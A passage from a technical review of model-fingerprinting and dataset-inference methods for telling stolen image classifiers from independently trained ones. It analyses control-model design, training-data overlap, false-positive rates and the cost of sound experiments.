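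*LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trains only one independent model for the building stage. For a ResNet-18 victim on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 categories, this model is a DenseNet-169. To make up for having so few models, the method adds checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model saved during training. It takes them from both the victim and the independent model every 20 epochs (passes through the training data), from epoch 400 to epoch 600. This range leaves out earlier checkpoints, which give almost random outputs, and later ones, which barely differ from the finished model. Each fingerprint input has its own tiny verifier, which turns the suspect's output into a confidence value between 0 and 1. The final score is the average of these values.

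The test set for this method contains 91 pirated and 100 independent models, none of which were used at the building stage. The independent models have nine architectures, including the victim's. The AUC on CIFAR-100 was 0.936. More independent models still helped when Yang, Geng and colleagues tried them in a task that predicts properties of molecules. The AUC rose from 0.80 with one trained model of each kind to 0.86 with two and 0.94 with five. Checkpoints can add variety at the building stage with little extra compute, but they can't replace test controls. Snapshots of one training run share their starting weights and most of their history, so their scores are weak evidence of how a separately trained model would score.

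Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IrisFP*, use nine independent models to build the fingerprint, with three seeds for each of three architectures, and nine pirated ones. They generate groups of inputs close to the point where many category boundaries meet, then keep the groups that best separate the two sets of models. For each group they compute

d = (μ_V − μ_I) / √(½(σ_V² + σ_I²)),

where μ_V and σ_V are the average and standard deviation of the pirated models' matching rates, and μ_I and σ_I are those of the independent models. A large d means that the averages are far apart compared with the variation within each set. Each group then gets its own threshold, also computed from these 18 models. For a ResNet-18 victim on CIFAR-100, the AUC on unseen models rose from 0.79 with one building model of each kind to 0.92 with twelve, and most of the gain came by the sixth.

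Geng and colleagues tested the finished method on another 120 pirated and 120 independent models. The independent ones had six architectures with 20 seeds each, and three of those architectures had not been used to build the method. Testing on separate models is good practice, but the headline figure averages over hard and easy cases. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 victim, the AUC was 0.893, and only 20 of the 120 independent models were ResNet-18s. If those 20 caused the entire shortfall of 0.107, the AUC against them alone would be 1 − 6 × 0.107 ≈ 0.36, worse than guessing. Nothing suggests that this happened, but ruling it out would require results for each architecture.

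| Method | Independent models used for building | Independent models held out for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Lukas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 18, all with the victim's architecture | five for the Confer score, and a further set for the AUC |
| Peng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5, none with the victim's architecture | 35, none with the victim's architecture |
| *LiteGuard*, CIFAR-100 | 1 and its checkpoints, with another architecture | 100, with nine architectures including the victim's |
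| *IrisFP*, ResNet-18 victim | 9, with three architectures including the victim's | 120, with six architectures including the victim's |

Both 2026 papers also retested the universal-perturbation method. With a ResNet-18 victim on CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues had reported an AUC of 1.0, but Geng and colleagues measured 0.73. The new test set included independent models with the victim's architecture, but it also included harder pirated models, such as adversarially trained copies, for which the AUC was only 0.35. Yang, Geng and colleagues measured 0.75 on CIFAR-100, and 0.70 when the only pirated models were distilled ones, which are the closest to the extracted models in the original experiments. The 0.70 suggests that the controls were part of the problem, but it could also be a result of their setup, which allowed only one model of each kind for training. These lower figures all come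 from researchers who were promoting rival methods. The original 1.0 doesn't carry over to a wider range of models, but nobody has yet isolated the effect of adding the victim's architecture.

Neither 2026 paper reports varying the training data of its control models, so even their large test sets seem to cover only the left column of the two-by-two design.

### A costed plan for a small image classifier

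Suppose the victim is a ResNet-18 that sorts small images into ten categories. Its owner trained it on 50,000 public images, and another 50,000 from the same source are available. The plan below fills all four cells and keeps the three jobs separate.

| Job | Independent models per cell | Independent models in all | Pirated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the fingerprint | 3 | 12 | 6 extracted, 6 modified copies |
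| Setting the threshold | 20 | 80 | none |
| Measuring the errors | 60 | 240 | 30 extracted, 30 modified copies |

The cells for other architectures should contain at least four designs, with one reserved for the last group to show how the test performs on a design absent from the earlier groups. Before computing any similarity scores, the tester should assign every model to a group and set an accuracy requirement, such as accuracy within two percentage points of the victim's. Discarding controls because of their similarity scores would bias the result.

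Published timings are a poor guide to how long preparation takes. Geng and colleagues report that the whole preparation for a ResNet-18 victim, including training the building models, takes 62 minutes on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Their recipe trains each of the nine independent models for 600 epochs, a total of 5,400. Even if those epochs took up all 62 minutes, each would last only about 0.7 seconds, which is implausibly fast for ordinary training code. It is safer to time one run first.

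For example, if an epoch takes 15 seconds, a full training run of 600 epochs takes 2.5 hours. Training the 332 independent and 36 extracted models then takes 920 hours, and the 36 modified copies add 9 hours at 15 minutes each. At an assumed rental price of 2 dollars an hour, the total of 929 hours costs about 1,860 dollars before staff time.

If the test then flags none of the 60 held-out controls in a cell, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the false positive rate for that kind of model is below 5 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent in every cell would take 299 held-out controls per cell and cost about 4,800 dollars more. The plan costs less if the suspect's maker discloses the model's architecture and training data, because the tester then needs only the matching cell, which reduces the number of independent models from 332 to 83.

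This is affordable because the classifier is small. If one training run cost 10,000 dollars, the same 368 full runs would cost about 3.7 million.

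## Measuring overlap and its effect on the score

An honest competitor may have trained on all of the victim's data, on none of it, or on some share in between. Sun and colleagues measure that share with the *overlap rate*, the number of records that appear in both training sets divided by the number in the victim's. If X_v is the victim's training set and X_h the independent model's, then

overlap = |X_h ∩ X_v| / |X_v|.

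A record here is an input together with its label, so two companies that own the same photographs but label them for different purposes share no records.

### Why one ratio is not enough

The formula ignores whatever else the independent model learned from. Suppose the victim trained on 50,000 images and a competitor on 500,000, including all of the victim's. The overlap rate is 1, but the shared images make up only a tenth of the competitor's data:

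|X_h ∩ X_v| / |X_h| = 50,000 / 500,000 = 0.10.

A smaller rival that trained only on the victim's 50,000 images also has an overlap rate of 1, and a reverse ratio of 1. Its model will probably resemble the victim's more than the larger competitor's does, because it had nothing else to learn from. Controls trained on those images alone suit a dispute with the smaller rival, but they would probably score too high in a dispute with the larger competitor. A tester should therefore report both ratios, or the overlap rate and the sizes of both sets. The two ratios are equal when the sets are the same size.

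Overlap also arises without anyone choosing it. Peng and colleagues gave the victim and each independent model 30,000 of FashionMNIST's 60,000 training images. If the draw is random, each of the victim's images has an even chance of being in the other set, so the expected number of shared images is 15,000. The standard deviation is

√(30,000 × ½ × ½ × 30,000/59,999) ≈ 61,

so the overlap rate is 0.50 and hardly varies from one model to the next. The AUC of 1.0 that Peng and colleagues reported on this dataset is therefore a result for models at an overlap of about 0.50.

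### How shared data makes models alike

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of models at overlap rates from 0 to 1. The two models in each pair had the same architecture and training sets of equal size. Li and colleagues compared them using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which tabulates how similarly each model represents every pair of inputs internally, then measures how well the two models' tables match, with 1 as the maximum.

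CKA rose steadily with overlap for image classifiers on three datasets and for small language models, and the only exceptions were among small image-generating networks. Differences in accuracy don't explain the rise, at least on CIFAR-10, where the classifiers' accuracy averaged 92.3 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. In another experiment, the two models were trained on identical images with different labels, such as the shape in each image or the digit. CKA was higher when the labels had more in common, which is a good reason to count the label as part of the record.

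CKA requires access to both models' internal activity, which a black-box tester doesn't have. The closest recent measurement for outputs comes from chemistry. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) resampled a training set many times and trained a new classifier on each resample. On nine datasets, two such classifiers differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they disagreed on 8.0 to 21.8 per cent of the test molecules.

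Prastalo and Jablonka estimate that two resamples share about 40 per cent of the whole pool. Each resample contains only about 63 per cent of the pool, because some records are drawn more than once, so the overlap rate as defined above is 0.40 / 0.63 ≈ 0.63. Even at this fairly high overlap, there was plenty of disagreement between honest models for a fingerprint to use, but the 30 per cent of molecules most likely to change class accounted for 58 to 100 per cent of it. Since testers choose fingerprint inputs because they are unusual, agreement on ordinary test data is a poor guide to how overlap affects a fingerprint score.

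*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why models trained on the same data share some mistakes but not others. A model may get an input wrong because its training sample contained nothing like it. Retraining on the same sample with a new seed won't fix that mistake, but it will often fix one that came from an unlucky seed.

Their example of a gap in the data is a rare group of people who are missing from the training sample. We can extend it to partial overlap. Suppose the group is one person in 10,000 and the victim has n = 30,000 records. With p = 1/10,000, the victim's sample misses the group entirely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 0.05. If that happens, a second model with a training set of the same size and overlap rate α also misses the group with probability

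(1 − p)^((1 − α)n) ≈ e^(−3(1 − α)),

because only its (1 − α)n unshared records could include anyone from the group.

| Overlap rate | Chance that the second model has the same gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

Raising the overlap from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 0.26 to the score, more than raising it from 0 to 0.5. An experiment that stops at 0.9 could miss much of the effect, and a straight line fitted to its results would not show the steep rise.

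Training-data overlap also affects which inputs make a good fingerprint. If the victim model gets an input wrong because of a gap in its training data, an honest developer's model trained on the same data will tend to get it wrong too. It is safer to use inputs on which the victim differs from copies retrained on the same data with new seeds. An extracted model can still pick up those differences because it learns from the victim's answers.

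Comparing models already on the market can't establish how much of their resemblance comes from shared data. The correlated forecasting errors in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, for example, could also come from similar training on human feedback or similar architectures. Kim and colleagues found that language models' errors were more correlated if the models came from the same company, shared a base architecture or were similar in size. Isolating the effect of overlap requires an experiment that varies the overlap and keeps track of architecture.

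### Peng and colleagues' overlap sweep

In 2022, Peng and colleagues trained 20 independent models on FashionMNIST, with overlap rates from 0 to 0.9, and scored each one against the victim. They expected an independent model to be harder to distinguish from a pirated one if it shared more data with the victim, and held that a trustworthy test should not be affected by this overlap. They concluded that overlap did not undermine verification. They present the scores in a chart but give no slope or error rate.

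FashionMNIST was an easy dataset for this test because the average scores of pirated and independent models differed by at least 0.77. Overlap could have raised the independent models' scores by 0.3 and still left a gap of at least 0.47. On TinyImageNet, the same rise would have reduced the smallest gap from 0.43 to 0.13.

The sweep also had no independently trained model at overlap 1, even though a developer who downloads a public dataset will usually train on all of it. Such a model would be the hardest to distinguish from a stolen one.

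The encoder that computed the scores had already been trained on other independent models, at an overlap of about 0.50, to place such models far from the victim. This training is a legitimate part of the method, but it means the result can't be carried over to fingerprints that don't use a trained encoder.

The sweep was demanding in one respect, because the fingerprint images came from the victim's own training set. An independent model with an overlap rate of 0.9 had trained on about 90 of the 100 images in each fingerprint, and a model with no overlap had trained on none. If training on those images had made a model much more similar to the victim, the scores should have shown it.

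A weaker pull could have gone unnoticed, because 20 models are too few to measure it. If we fit a straight line to the scores, the standard error of its slope is

s / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores around the line, xᵢ is the overlap rate of model i and x̄ is the average overlap rate. For 20 models spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, the sum is about 1.5. If s is 0.1, the standard error is 0.082 and the 95 per cent margin is about ±0.16 per unit of overlap. Independent models' scores could therefore rise by 0.15 between no overlap and complete overlap, and the experiment might well not detect it.

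Narrowing the margin to ±0.05 would take about 154 models spread over eleven overlap levels from 0 to 1. Putting half the models at 0 and half at 1 would take only 62, but that design couldn't detect a steep rise in the score near 1.

### DeepCore

Sun and colleagues tested DeepCore on independent models with overlap rates up to 1, including some with the victim's architecture. DeepCore uses *core points*, which are images as far inside a category as the method can push them, rather than inputs near a boundary between categories.

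To make one, DeepCore takes a random image and repeatedly alters its pixels to raise the victim's confidence in category i. It does this by reducing

loss = −log σ(f_v(φᵢ))ᵢ,

where φᵢ is the image, f_v gives the victim's raw score for each category, and σ (the softmax function) turns those scores into probabilities. As it goes, DeepCore estimates the image's distance from the nearest boundary by nudging a copy of it until the victim's label changes. It stops when this distance settles. There is at most one core point per category, so a fingerprint for CIFAR-10 needs no more than ten queries.

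Labels are not very informative this far from a boundary, so DeepCore compares raw scores. For one CIFAR-10 category, Sun and colleagues report that independent and pirated models both scored about 1 point below the victim on the random starting images. After 300 rounds of alteration, the victim's score had risen to 67, with pirated models averaging 41 points below it and independent models 59 points below. The altered images raise the victim's score in particular, and its copies inherit part of that response.

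The simplest version of the test adds up these differences over all categories (the L1 distance). It requires the raw scores, which a commercial interface may not return. Another version calculates the cosine of the angle between a model's outputs for each pair of core points, and compares the suspect's table of cosines with the victim's. In both versions, the suspect counts as pirated if its distance from the victim is below a threshold. A third version sorts models into clusters of independent models, modified copies and extracted models.

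Sun and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 between the victim, the independent models and the thief in the ratio 2:2:1. They varied the overlap between the victim's and the independent models' training sets from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They tested 21 independent models, ten with the victim's architecture (ResNet) and eleven with DenseNet, and 80 pirated models. The pirated models were of eight kinds, with ten of each: pruned, fine-tuned in the last layer, fine-tuned throughout, adversarially trained, and extracted in four ways.

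Sun and colleagues compared DeepCore with Peng and colleagues' method and two others from 2022, MetaFinger and SAC. MetaFinger also uses inputs from inside the categories. SAC uses correlations among a model's answers, either on images that the victim gets wrong (SAC-w) or on images spliced together from others (SAC-m). In the table, "false identification" is the false positive rate and "missed" is the false negative rate.

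| Method | False identification, CIFAR-10 | False identification, CIFAR-100 | Missed, CIFAR-10 | Missed, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaFinger | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| SAC-w | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| SAC-m | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Peng and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| DeepCore, L1 distance | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| DeepCore, cosine distance | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
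| DeepCore, clustering | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

MetaFinger detected most of the stolen models, but on CIFAR-100 it also flagged nearly every independently trained model as stolen. A stricter threshold might have reduced these false positives, but more stolen models would have gone undetected. SAC-w may have performed badly because models trained on the same data tend to misclassify the same images.

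Peng and colleagues' method did well, and this result is better evidence than the original sweep because it comes from researchers with a rival method. But it is hard to reconcile with the AUC of 0.73 that Geng and colleagues measured for the same method on CIFAR-10. A test that catches 96 per cent of pirated models while flagging 5 per cent of independent ones must have an AUC of at least 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.91. The two teams must have used quite different models or implementations.

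The differences among the last four rows are too small to rank the methods on false positives. With 21 independent models, each false positive adds 0.048 to the rate, so 0.00 and 0.05 differ by one model. Even a method that flagged none of the 21 could have an underlying false positive rate of up to 13 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Some of the published rates, such as 0.65 and 0.94, don't correspond to a whole number of models out of 21 and may be averages over several runs.

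DeepCore also chose its thresholds from the distances of "various existing models", using values that separated independent models from pirated ones. If the test used those same models, the error rates are too favourable.

The main difficulty in measuring the effect of overlap is that the table pools all the levels. Sun and colleagues gave only pooled rates in their 2024 preprint, and the 2025 conference version has the same table with no breakdown. With 21 models and eleven levels, there are about two models per level on average. If there were two at overlap 1 and a method flagged neither, the false positive rate at that level could still be as high as 78 per cent. If the only model it flagged was one of those two, it would have accused half of the honest developers with exactly the victim's data, although the pooled rate would be only 0.05. The table therefore doesn't show whether overlap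 affects a method's false positive rate.

### A better sweep

The design below would measure how training-data overlap affects the similarity score for a small image classifier. It assumes a pool of 50,000 images, with the victim trained on 25,000 of them. Except in the last row, every independent model also trains on 25,000 images, so that overlap varies while the amount of training data stays the same.

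| Overlap rate | Models with the victim's architecture | Models with other architectures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 1, trained on the whole pool | 20 | 20 |

The last row has an overlap rate of 1 but a reverse ratio of 0.5. Comparing it with the row above shows whether additional data makes an independently trained model less similar to the victim, though the larger training set may also make that model more accurate.

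Most of the models have either no overlap or complete overlap, because models at these two ends give the most precise estimate of the effect's size. If scores vary by 0.1, the 60 models at each end are enough to measure the rise between them to within ±0.04 for each column. The difference between the two columns' rises is then accurate to about ±0.05, which is enough to detect whether shared data and shared architecture substantially reinforce each other. The levels at 0.75 and 0.9 are included to detect a rise that occurs mainly at high overlap, as in the missing-group example.

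The models at overlap 0 matter as much as those at overlap 1, because similarity scores can be high even without shared training data. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for several common training methods, models trained on separate samples can come to agree almost completely.

At the speed and price assumed for the costed plan above, a training run on 25,000 images takes 1.25 hours and a run on the whole pool takes 2.5 hours. Training the 400 models would take 550 hours and cost about $1,100.

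Before dividing the pool, the tester should remove near-duplicates, such as two crops of one photograph. Otherwise a set meant to share nothing with the victim's may contain slightly altered copies of its records. If a share d of the set's new records are near-duplicates of different victim records that the set doesn't already contain, the effective overlap rate is α + (1 − α)d. With d = 0.10, a nominal rate of 0 is effectively 0.10, while a nominal rate of 1 is unchanged. The sweep then covers only 0.10 to 1, so using the nominal rates understates the effect per unit of overlap.

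Duplicates are hard to remove completely. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) describes an audit of a face-recognition training collection from which earlier researchers had tried to remove everyone who appeared in a standard test set. The audit still flagged 14 per cent of the test subjects as present, and a manual check of 100 of them suggested that the true figure was about 9.9 per cent. The auditors used a face matcher trained on a different collection and set its threshold so that it flagged only 0.1 per cent of people known to be absent. A tester could check other kinds of images in the same way, by calibrating the matcher on pairs known to be different and then inspecting a sample of the matches by eye.

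The tester should score every model with two fingerprints, one made from the victim's training images and one made from images that no model in the experiment was trained on. Peng and colleagues note that their method doesn't require images from the training set. If overlap raises the score only with the first fingerprint, the cause is probably that the models were trained on images used to make it, and the tester can avoid the problem by using new images.

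For every cell of the table, the tester should publish the highest scores as well as the mean, because an accusation depends on whether an individual model crosses the threshold. A group of 60 models has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from the top 5 per cent of scores. The chance is 64 per cent with 20 models and 10 per cent with two, which is roughly how many DeepCore had at each level. Larger groups tend to have higher maximum scores, so a comparison of the maximums in a cell of 60 and a cell of 20 should use random subsets of 20 from the larger cell.

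Even 60 models are too few to establish a very low error rate. *Contamination at the Operating Point* cites a rule from biometrics that an error rate should be based on at least 30 observed errors, or ten under a looser version. For a false positive rate of 1 per cent, that means about 3,000 independent models in each cell, or 1,000 under the looser rule. The 299 models calculated earlier are enough to show that the rate is below 1 per cent if the test flags none of them, but not to measure it precisely.

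## False matches when no training records are shared

An honest competitor's model can look stolen even if it shares no training records with the victim's. The two companies may have collected photographs of the same kinds of object, fine-tuned the same public base model, or trained on answers from the same third model. An overlap rate of zero does not rule out any of these causes of similarity.

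The best-documented false matches of this kind come from dataset inference, Maini and colleagues' method for detecting whether a model has learned from the victim's private records. The method should be less prone to such errors because it tests for traces of particular records rather than for general resemblance.

### How dataset inference works

Training tends to push a classifier's decision boundary away from the training records, so a record the model trained on should lie further from the boundary than a similar one it didn't train on. The difference is small compared with the natural variation between records, but averaging over several records can reveal it.

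1. The owner estimates how far each record lies from the boundary. With access to a model's weights, a gradient search can find the smallest change that moves an image into each of the other categories. With black-box access, the owner uses a random walk called Blind Walk, which adds noise to the image in one random direction, step by step, until the label changes. Thirty walks give thirty distances for each record.
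2. The owner first does this on the victim model, using private training records and public records that the victim never trained on. A regressor, here a small neural network that outputs a single number, learns to give low scores to private records and high scores to public ones.
3. The owner repeats the walks on the suspect and feeds the distances to the same regressor. The result is the mean difference Δμ, the average score of the public records minus that of the private ones.
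4. A t-test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the suspect responded to both sets alike. If p is below a chosen level such as 0.01, the owner calls the suspect stolen. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

Ten private records were often enough to distinguish a stolen copy from an independently trained model. On CIFAR-10, an exact copy of the victim had a Δμ of 1.82 and a p-value near 10⁻⁴², while the independently trained control had a p-value of 0.68.

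A tiny p-value makes chance an implausible explanation for the difference between the two sets of records, but it can't show that training caused the difference unless the sets are otherwise alike.

### What the mathematics predicts

Maini and colleagues proved that the method works in a simplified setting. Each record has a label y of +1 or −1, a signal y·u that reveals the label, and D coordinates of Gaussian noise with variance σ². A linear classifier starts from zero weights and trains in one pass over m records. It learns each record's noise along with the signal, so its margin (the label times the output) is larger on training records than on new ones by Dσ² on average. The owner calls a model stolen if the margin gap between private and public records exceeds half of that, Dσ²/2.

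Szyller and colleagues calculated how often this rule flags an independent model trained on m other records from the same distribution. Its average gap is zero, but with k private and k public records the gap varies around zero with variance 2mDσ⁴/k. The chance of a false positive is therefore

P(false positive) = 1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For D = 10 and m = 50,000, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the formula gives the following.

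| Private records revealed (k) | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.31 |
| 50,000 (all of them) | 0.13 |

The original proof covers only the last row, because it averages over all m records. Its worked example also uses D = 900, which makes the error negligible if the owner reveals all m records. If the owner reveals only ten, the chance of a false positive is still 0.44.

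A much larger D would reduce that, but Szyller and colleagues argue that it would also make the classifier far less accurate. They assume a weak signal, with ‖u‖ at most 1/√m, and substantial noise, with σ² above 1/(10√m). Accuracy on new records is then at most Φ(10/√D), which is 99.9 per cent for D = 10 and 63 per cent for D = 900.

The formula depends on the fixed cut-off at Dσ²/2, so it is a weaker objection to the practical method, which uses a t-test that accounts for the spread of the scores. In this linear setting an independent model has no average gap to detect, so a t-test at the 0.01 level would flag about 1 per cent of such models for any reasonable k. Revealing too few records would mainly cause missed thefts.

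Szyller and colleagues prove a different result for non-linear models, covering two feed-forward networks with the same architecture and ReLU activations (a standard function that sets negative values to zero), trained on separate samples from one distribution. With probability at least ½, the networks' expected margins differ by no more than a small amount ε, however many records the owner reveals. The researchers conclude that dataset inference will produce false positives at least half the time.

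The theorem does not establish that conclusion, and the experiment is stronger evidence for it. The proof treats both trained networks as small random perturbations of one common network, but networks trained from different seeds can have very different weights. In addition, dataset inference compares two sets of records on a single model, so similar margins across two models are not enough to produce a positive result.

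### Two halves of CIFAR-10

Szyller and colleagues randomly split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into two halves. They trained the victim on one half and an independent model on the other, and used CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images as the public set. They also trained a control on the public set, as they say the original experiment did. The figures below are averages over five runs with ten private records.

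| Model | Trained on | Accuracy | Mean difference Δμ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | first half | 87% | 1.62 | about 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Independent model | second half | 87% | 1.14 | about 10⁻⁸ |
| Original type of control | public set | 64% | −0.29 | 0.46 |

The independent model's training data included no private records, but the test still flagged it as stolen with high confidence. The false match was much weaker on CIFAR-100, where the independent model's Δμ was 0.32, compared with 1.80 for the victim, and its p-value was about 0.01.

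Revealing more records, up to 100, strengthened the evidence against the honest model, which is the opposite of what the linear formula predicts.

Szyller and colleagues attribute the false positives to the shared distribution, which gives the two models similar margins. This can't be the whole explanation. The independent model had trained on neither the private half nor the public set, so if the two sets were alike, its average distances would be about the same on both, and extra records should not strengthen the evidence that it was stolen. A steady difference of 1.14 suggests either that the private and public images differed in a way that affected both models, or that the regressor had adapted to the particular records used to train it.

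A tester can check for the first problem by comparing two sets that the model has never seen. *LLM Dataset Inference* did this for language models by running the test on two splits of the validation data from each part of a large text collection. For CIFAR-10, the tester could hold back a third slice of the original training images and use it in place of the test set. If the honest model's Δμ then fell to zero, the public set would have caused the false match.

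### Why the original control missed the problem

The original control was trained on the same public images that the regressor was given as examples of public records. Training would have pushed those images away from the control's own boundary, so the regressor would tend to score them as private. That lowers Δμ and makes a false positive less likely. The control's negative score is therefore weak evidence of how a competitor's model trained on neither set would score.

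The control was also weak, with 64 per cent accuracy against the victim's 87, because it had only 10,000 training images. But low accuracy alone doesn't prevent a false match. *Holmes* describes a network fine-tuned on noisy images, also with 64 per cent accuracy, that dataset inference flagged at a p-value of about 10⁻²¹. The choice of training data was probably the more serious flaw in the control.

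Szyller and colleagues tried two fixes on CIFAR-10. They added 10,000 images from the independent model's half to the regressor's training data, in case the regressor had fitted the public set too closely. The independent model's Δμ fell to 0.83, but its p-value also fell, to about 10⁻¹¹, which made the false evidence of theft statistically stronger. They also tested whether the regressor was too simple by doubling it from two layers to four and adding dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to limit overfitting. This gave a Δμ of 0.84 and a p-value of about 10⁻⁷, still a clear false positive.

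The test can also miss real data theft. A thief's model, adversarially trained on the victim's stolen records, had a Δμ of 0.12, compared with 1.14 for the honest model, so any threshold that flags the thief's model also flags the honest one. Adversarial training reduced the accuracy of the thief's model from 92 to 86 per cent.

### Signals from individual records

*VeriDIP* (2023) looks for private records with *membership inference*, a technique that guesses whether a model trained on a given record. Its score is the membership advantage,

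A = P(guess "member" | private record) − P(guess "member" | other record).

The simpler of its two versions uses the model's loss (its error on a record), which is usually lower for records in the training set. The other version trains many additional models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the suspect resembles more.

In all four comparisons in *VeriDIP*, the independent models' advantages stayed near zero, and their p-values were on the order of 0.1. With 200 private CIFAR-10 records, the loss-based version gave p-values of about 10⁻⁵ for victims and 10⁻³ for extracted models. In three of the comparisons, the independent models had trained on separate data drawn from the same distribution as the victim's, so a shared distribution does not necessarily cause a false match. In the fourth, they had trained on a different dataset of handwritten digits, which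 is a much easier case.

A record-level signal can be unaffected by a shared distribution because it depends on how a model changes when one particular record is added to or removed from its training set. Suppose the victim's private data include a blurred photograph of a deer that looks like a dog. Many independently trained models will misclassify it, however many other deer they were trained on, but a model trained on that photograph may have memorised its label. An enhanced version of the method finds such records using 100 extra models, each trained on a random half of the data. It then needs only five of these records to identify CIFAR-10 victims and their pirated copies.

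The same signal should respond to overlap. Suppose an independent model trained on a random share α of the victim's records, and memorised them as strongly as the victim did. If the attack guesses "member" with probability t for records in a model's training set and f for others, the model's advantage on the victim's data is

αt + (1 − α)f − f = α(t − f).

The advantage is zero without overlap and rises in proportion to it.

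*VeriDIP* did not test partial overlap, but its figures allow a rough estimate. With randomly chosen CIFAR-10 records, the loss-based version needed 42 private records to identify the victim at the 0.01 level and 185 to identify an extracted model. The number required grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so flagging an honest model trained on half the victim's records would take about 42 / 0.5² = 168. An owner who revealed enough records to catch the extracted model would therefore flag the honest one too.

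The extracted models also shared training data with the victim, because the simulated thief held 40 per cent of the victim's private records and used them to make the copy. By the same rule, the test would detect training on those records with about 42 / 0.4² ≈ 263 records, even if the thief had never queried the victim. It actually needed 185, which is only moderately fewer, so much of what it detected may have been shared data rather than copied answers.

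Maini and colleagues tested dataset inference with partial overlap on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers with a separate set of "extra" images. They trained the suspect models on the extra images plus a share of the victim's records, and the owner revealed ten private records.

| Share of the victim's records | Mean difference Δμ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.17 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.008 |
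| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.003 |

Most of the rise occurs between overlaps of 0 and 0.3. If the records were public, a developer who lawfully used three-tenths of them would look nearly as guilty as one who used them all. The result at zero overlap doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 experiment, because the extra images come from a separate part of SVHN rather than a random half of the victim's own collection.

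Record-level signals may be more useful for measuring overlap than for proving model theft. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) is part of the research on estimating how much of a dataset was used to train a model. Such an estimate could help a tester choose control models with about the right overlap when the suspect model's maker won't disclose the training data.

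### Shared base models

The non-linear theorem assumes that both models are small perturbations of one network. This is much more plausible when two companies fine-tune the same public base model than when they train networks from scratch, because the fine-tuned models start from identical weights and may change only slightly.

The VGG16 and ResNet18 that dataset inference misjudged in *Holmes* were both pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on separate halves of CIFAR-10. The ResNet18's p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁸ with the VGG16 as the victim, and the VGG16's was about 10⁻²⁸ with the roles reversed. The noisy network mentioned above was another VGG16, fine-tuned on the same half as the first but with heavy noise added to the images.

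These networks have different architectures, so they did not share base weights. However, their base models were trained on the same data, ImageNet, and their fine-tuning data came from the same distribution. Szyller and colleagues had already found false matches without any pre-training, so it isn't clear how much ImageNet contributed. To find out, a tester could fine-tune one base model separately on each half, then train two networks of the same design from scratch on the same halves. The difference between the two pairs' scores would show the effect of sharing a base model.

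According to *Holmes*, these false matches occur because models learn *common features*, which they would learn from any similar dataset, as well as features specific to their own data. A test that can't separate the two will count common features as evidence of theft. The paper proposes to fix this by building two reference models from the victim's materials.

1. The owner selects the 10 per cent of training images on which the victim has the lowest loss. The owner stamps a pattern on these images, gives them all the same label, and fine-tunes the victim on them together with the remaining data. The resulting *poisoned shadow model* P should keep the common features but lose what the victim had learned from the selected images.
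2. The owner removes the half of the training set with the lowest loss and fine-tunes the original base model on the rest. This *benign shadow model* B has the common features but has never trained on the selected images.
3. On the selected images, the owner subtracts P's outputs from the victim's and from B's. A small classifier learns to tell the two kinds of difference apart.
4. The owner subtracts P's outputs from the suspect's and runs a hypothesis test on the classifier's answers for 100 images.

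The main experiments used CLIP, a public image model, as the base. The table gives p-values, where anything below 0.01 counts as stolen.

| Suspect model | Dataset inference, CIFAR-10 | Shadow-model method, CIFAR-10 | Dataset inference, ImageNet | Shadow-model method, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³⁶ |
| Fine-tuned copy | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Extracted using labels | 0.28 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³² |
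| Extracted using raw scores | 0.26 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Independent | 10⁻⁹ | 0.20 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.99 |

Dataset inference wrongly flagged the independent model as stolen on both datasets. On ImageNet, the independent model's Δμ was 0.54, the same as the exact copy's. The new method avoided both false positives, but it needed both shadow models to do so. On CIFAR-10, the independent model's p-value fell to about 10⁻¹⁵ without the poisoned shadow model and to about 10⁻¹⁰ without the benign one.

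A test can also avoid false positives because it is too insensitive to detect most stolen models. In the same CIFAR-10 comparison, the universal-perturbation method of Peng and colleagues did not flag the independent model, but it also failed to flag five of the six kinds of pirated model.

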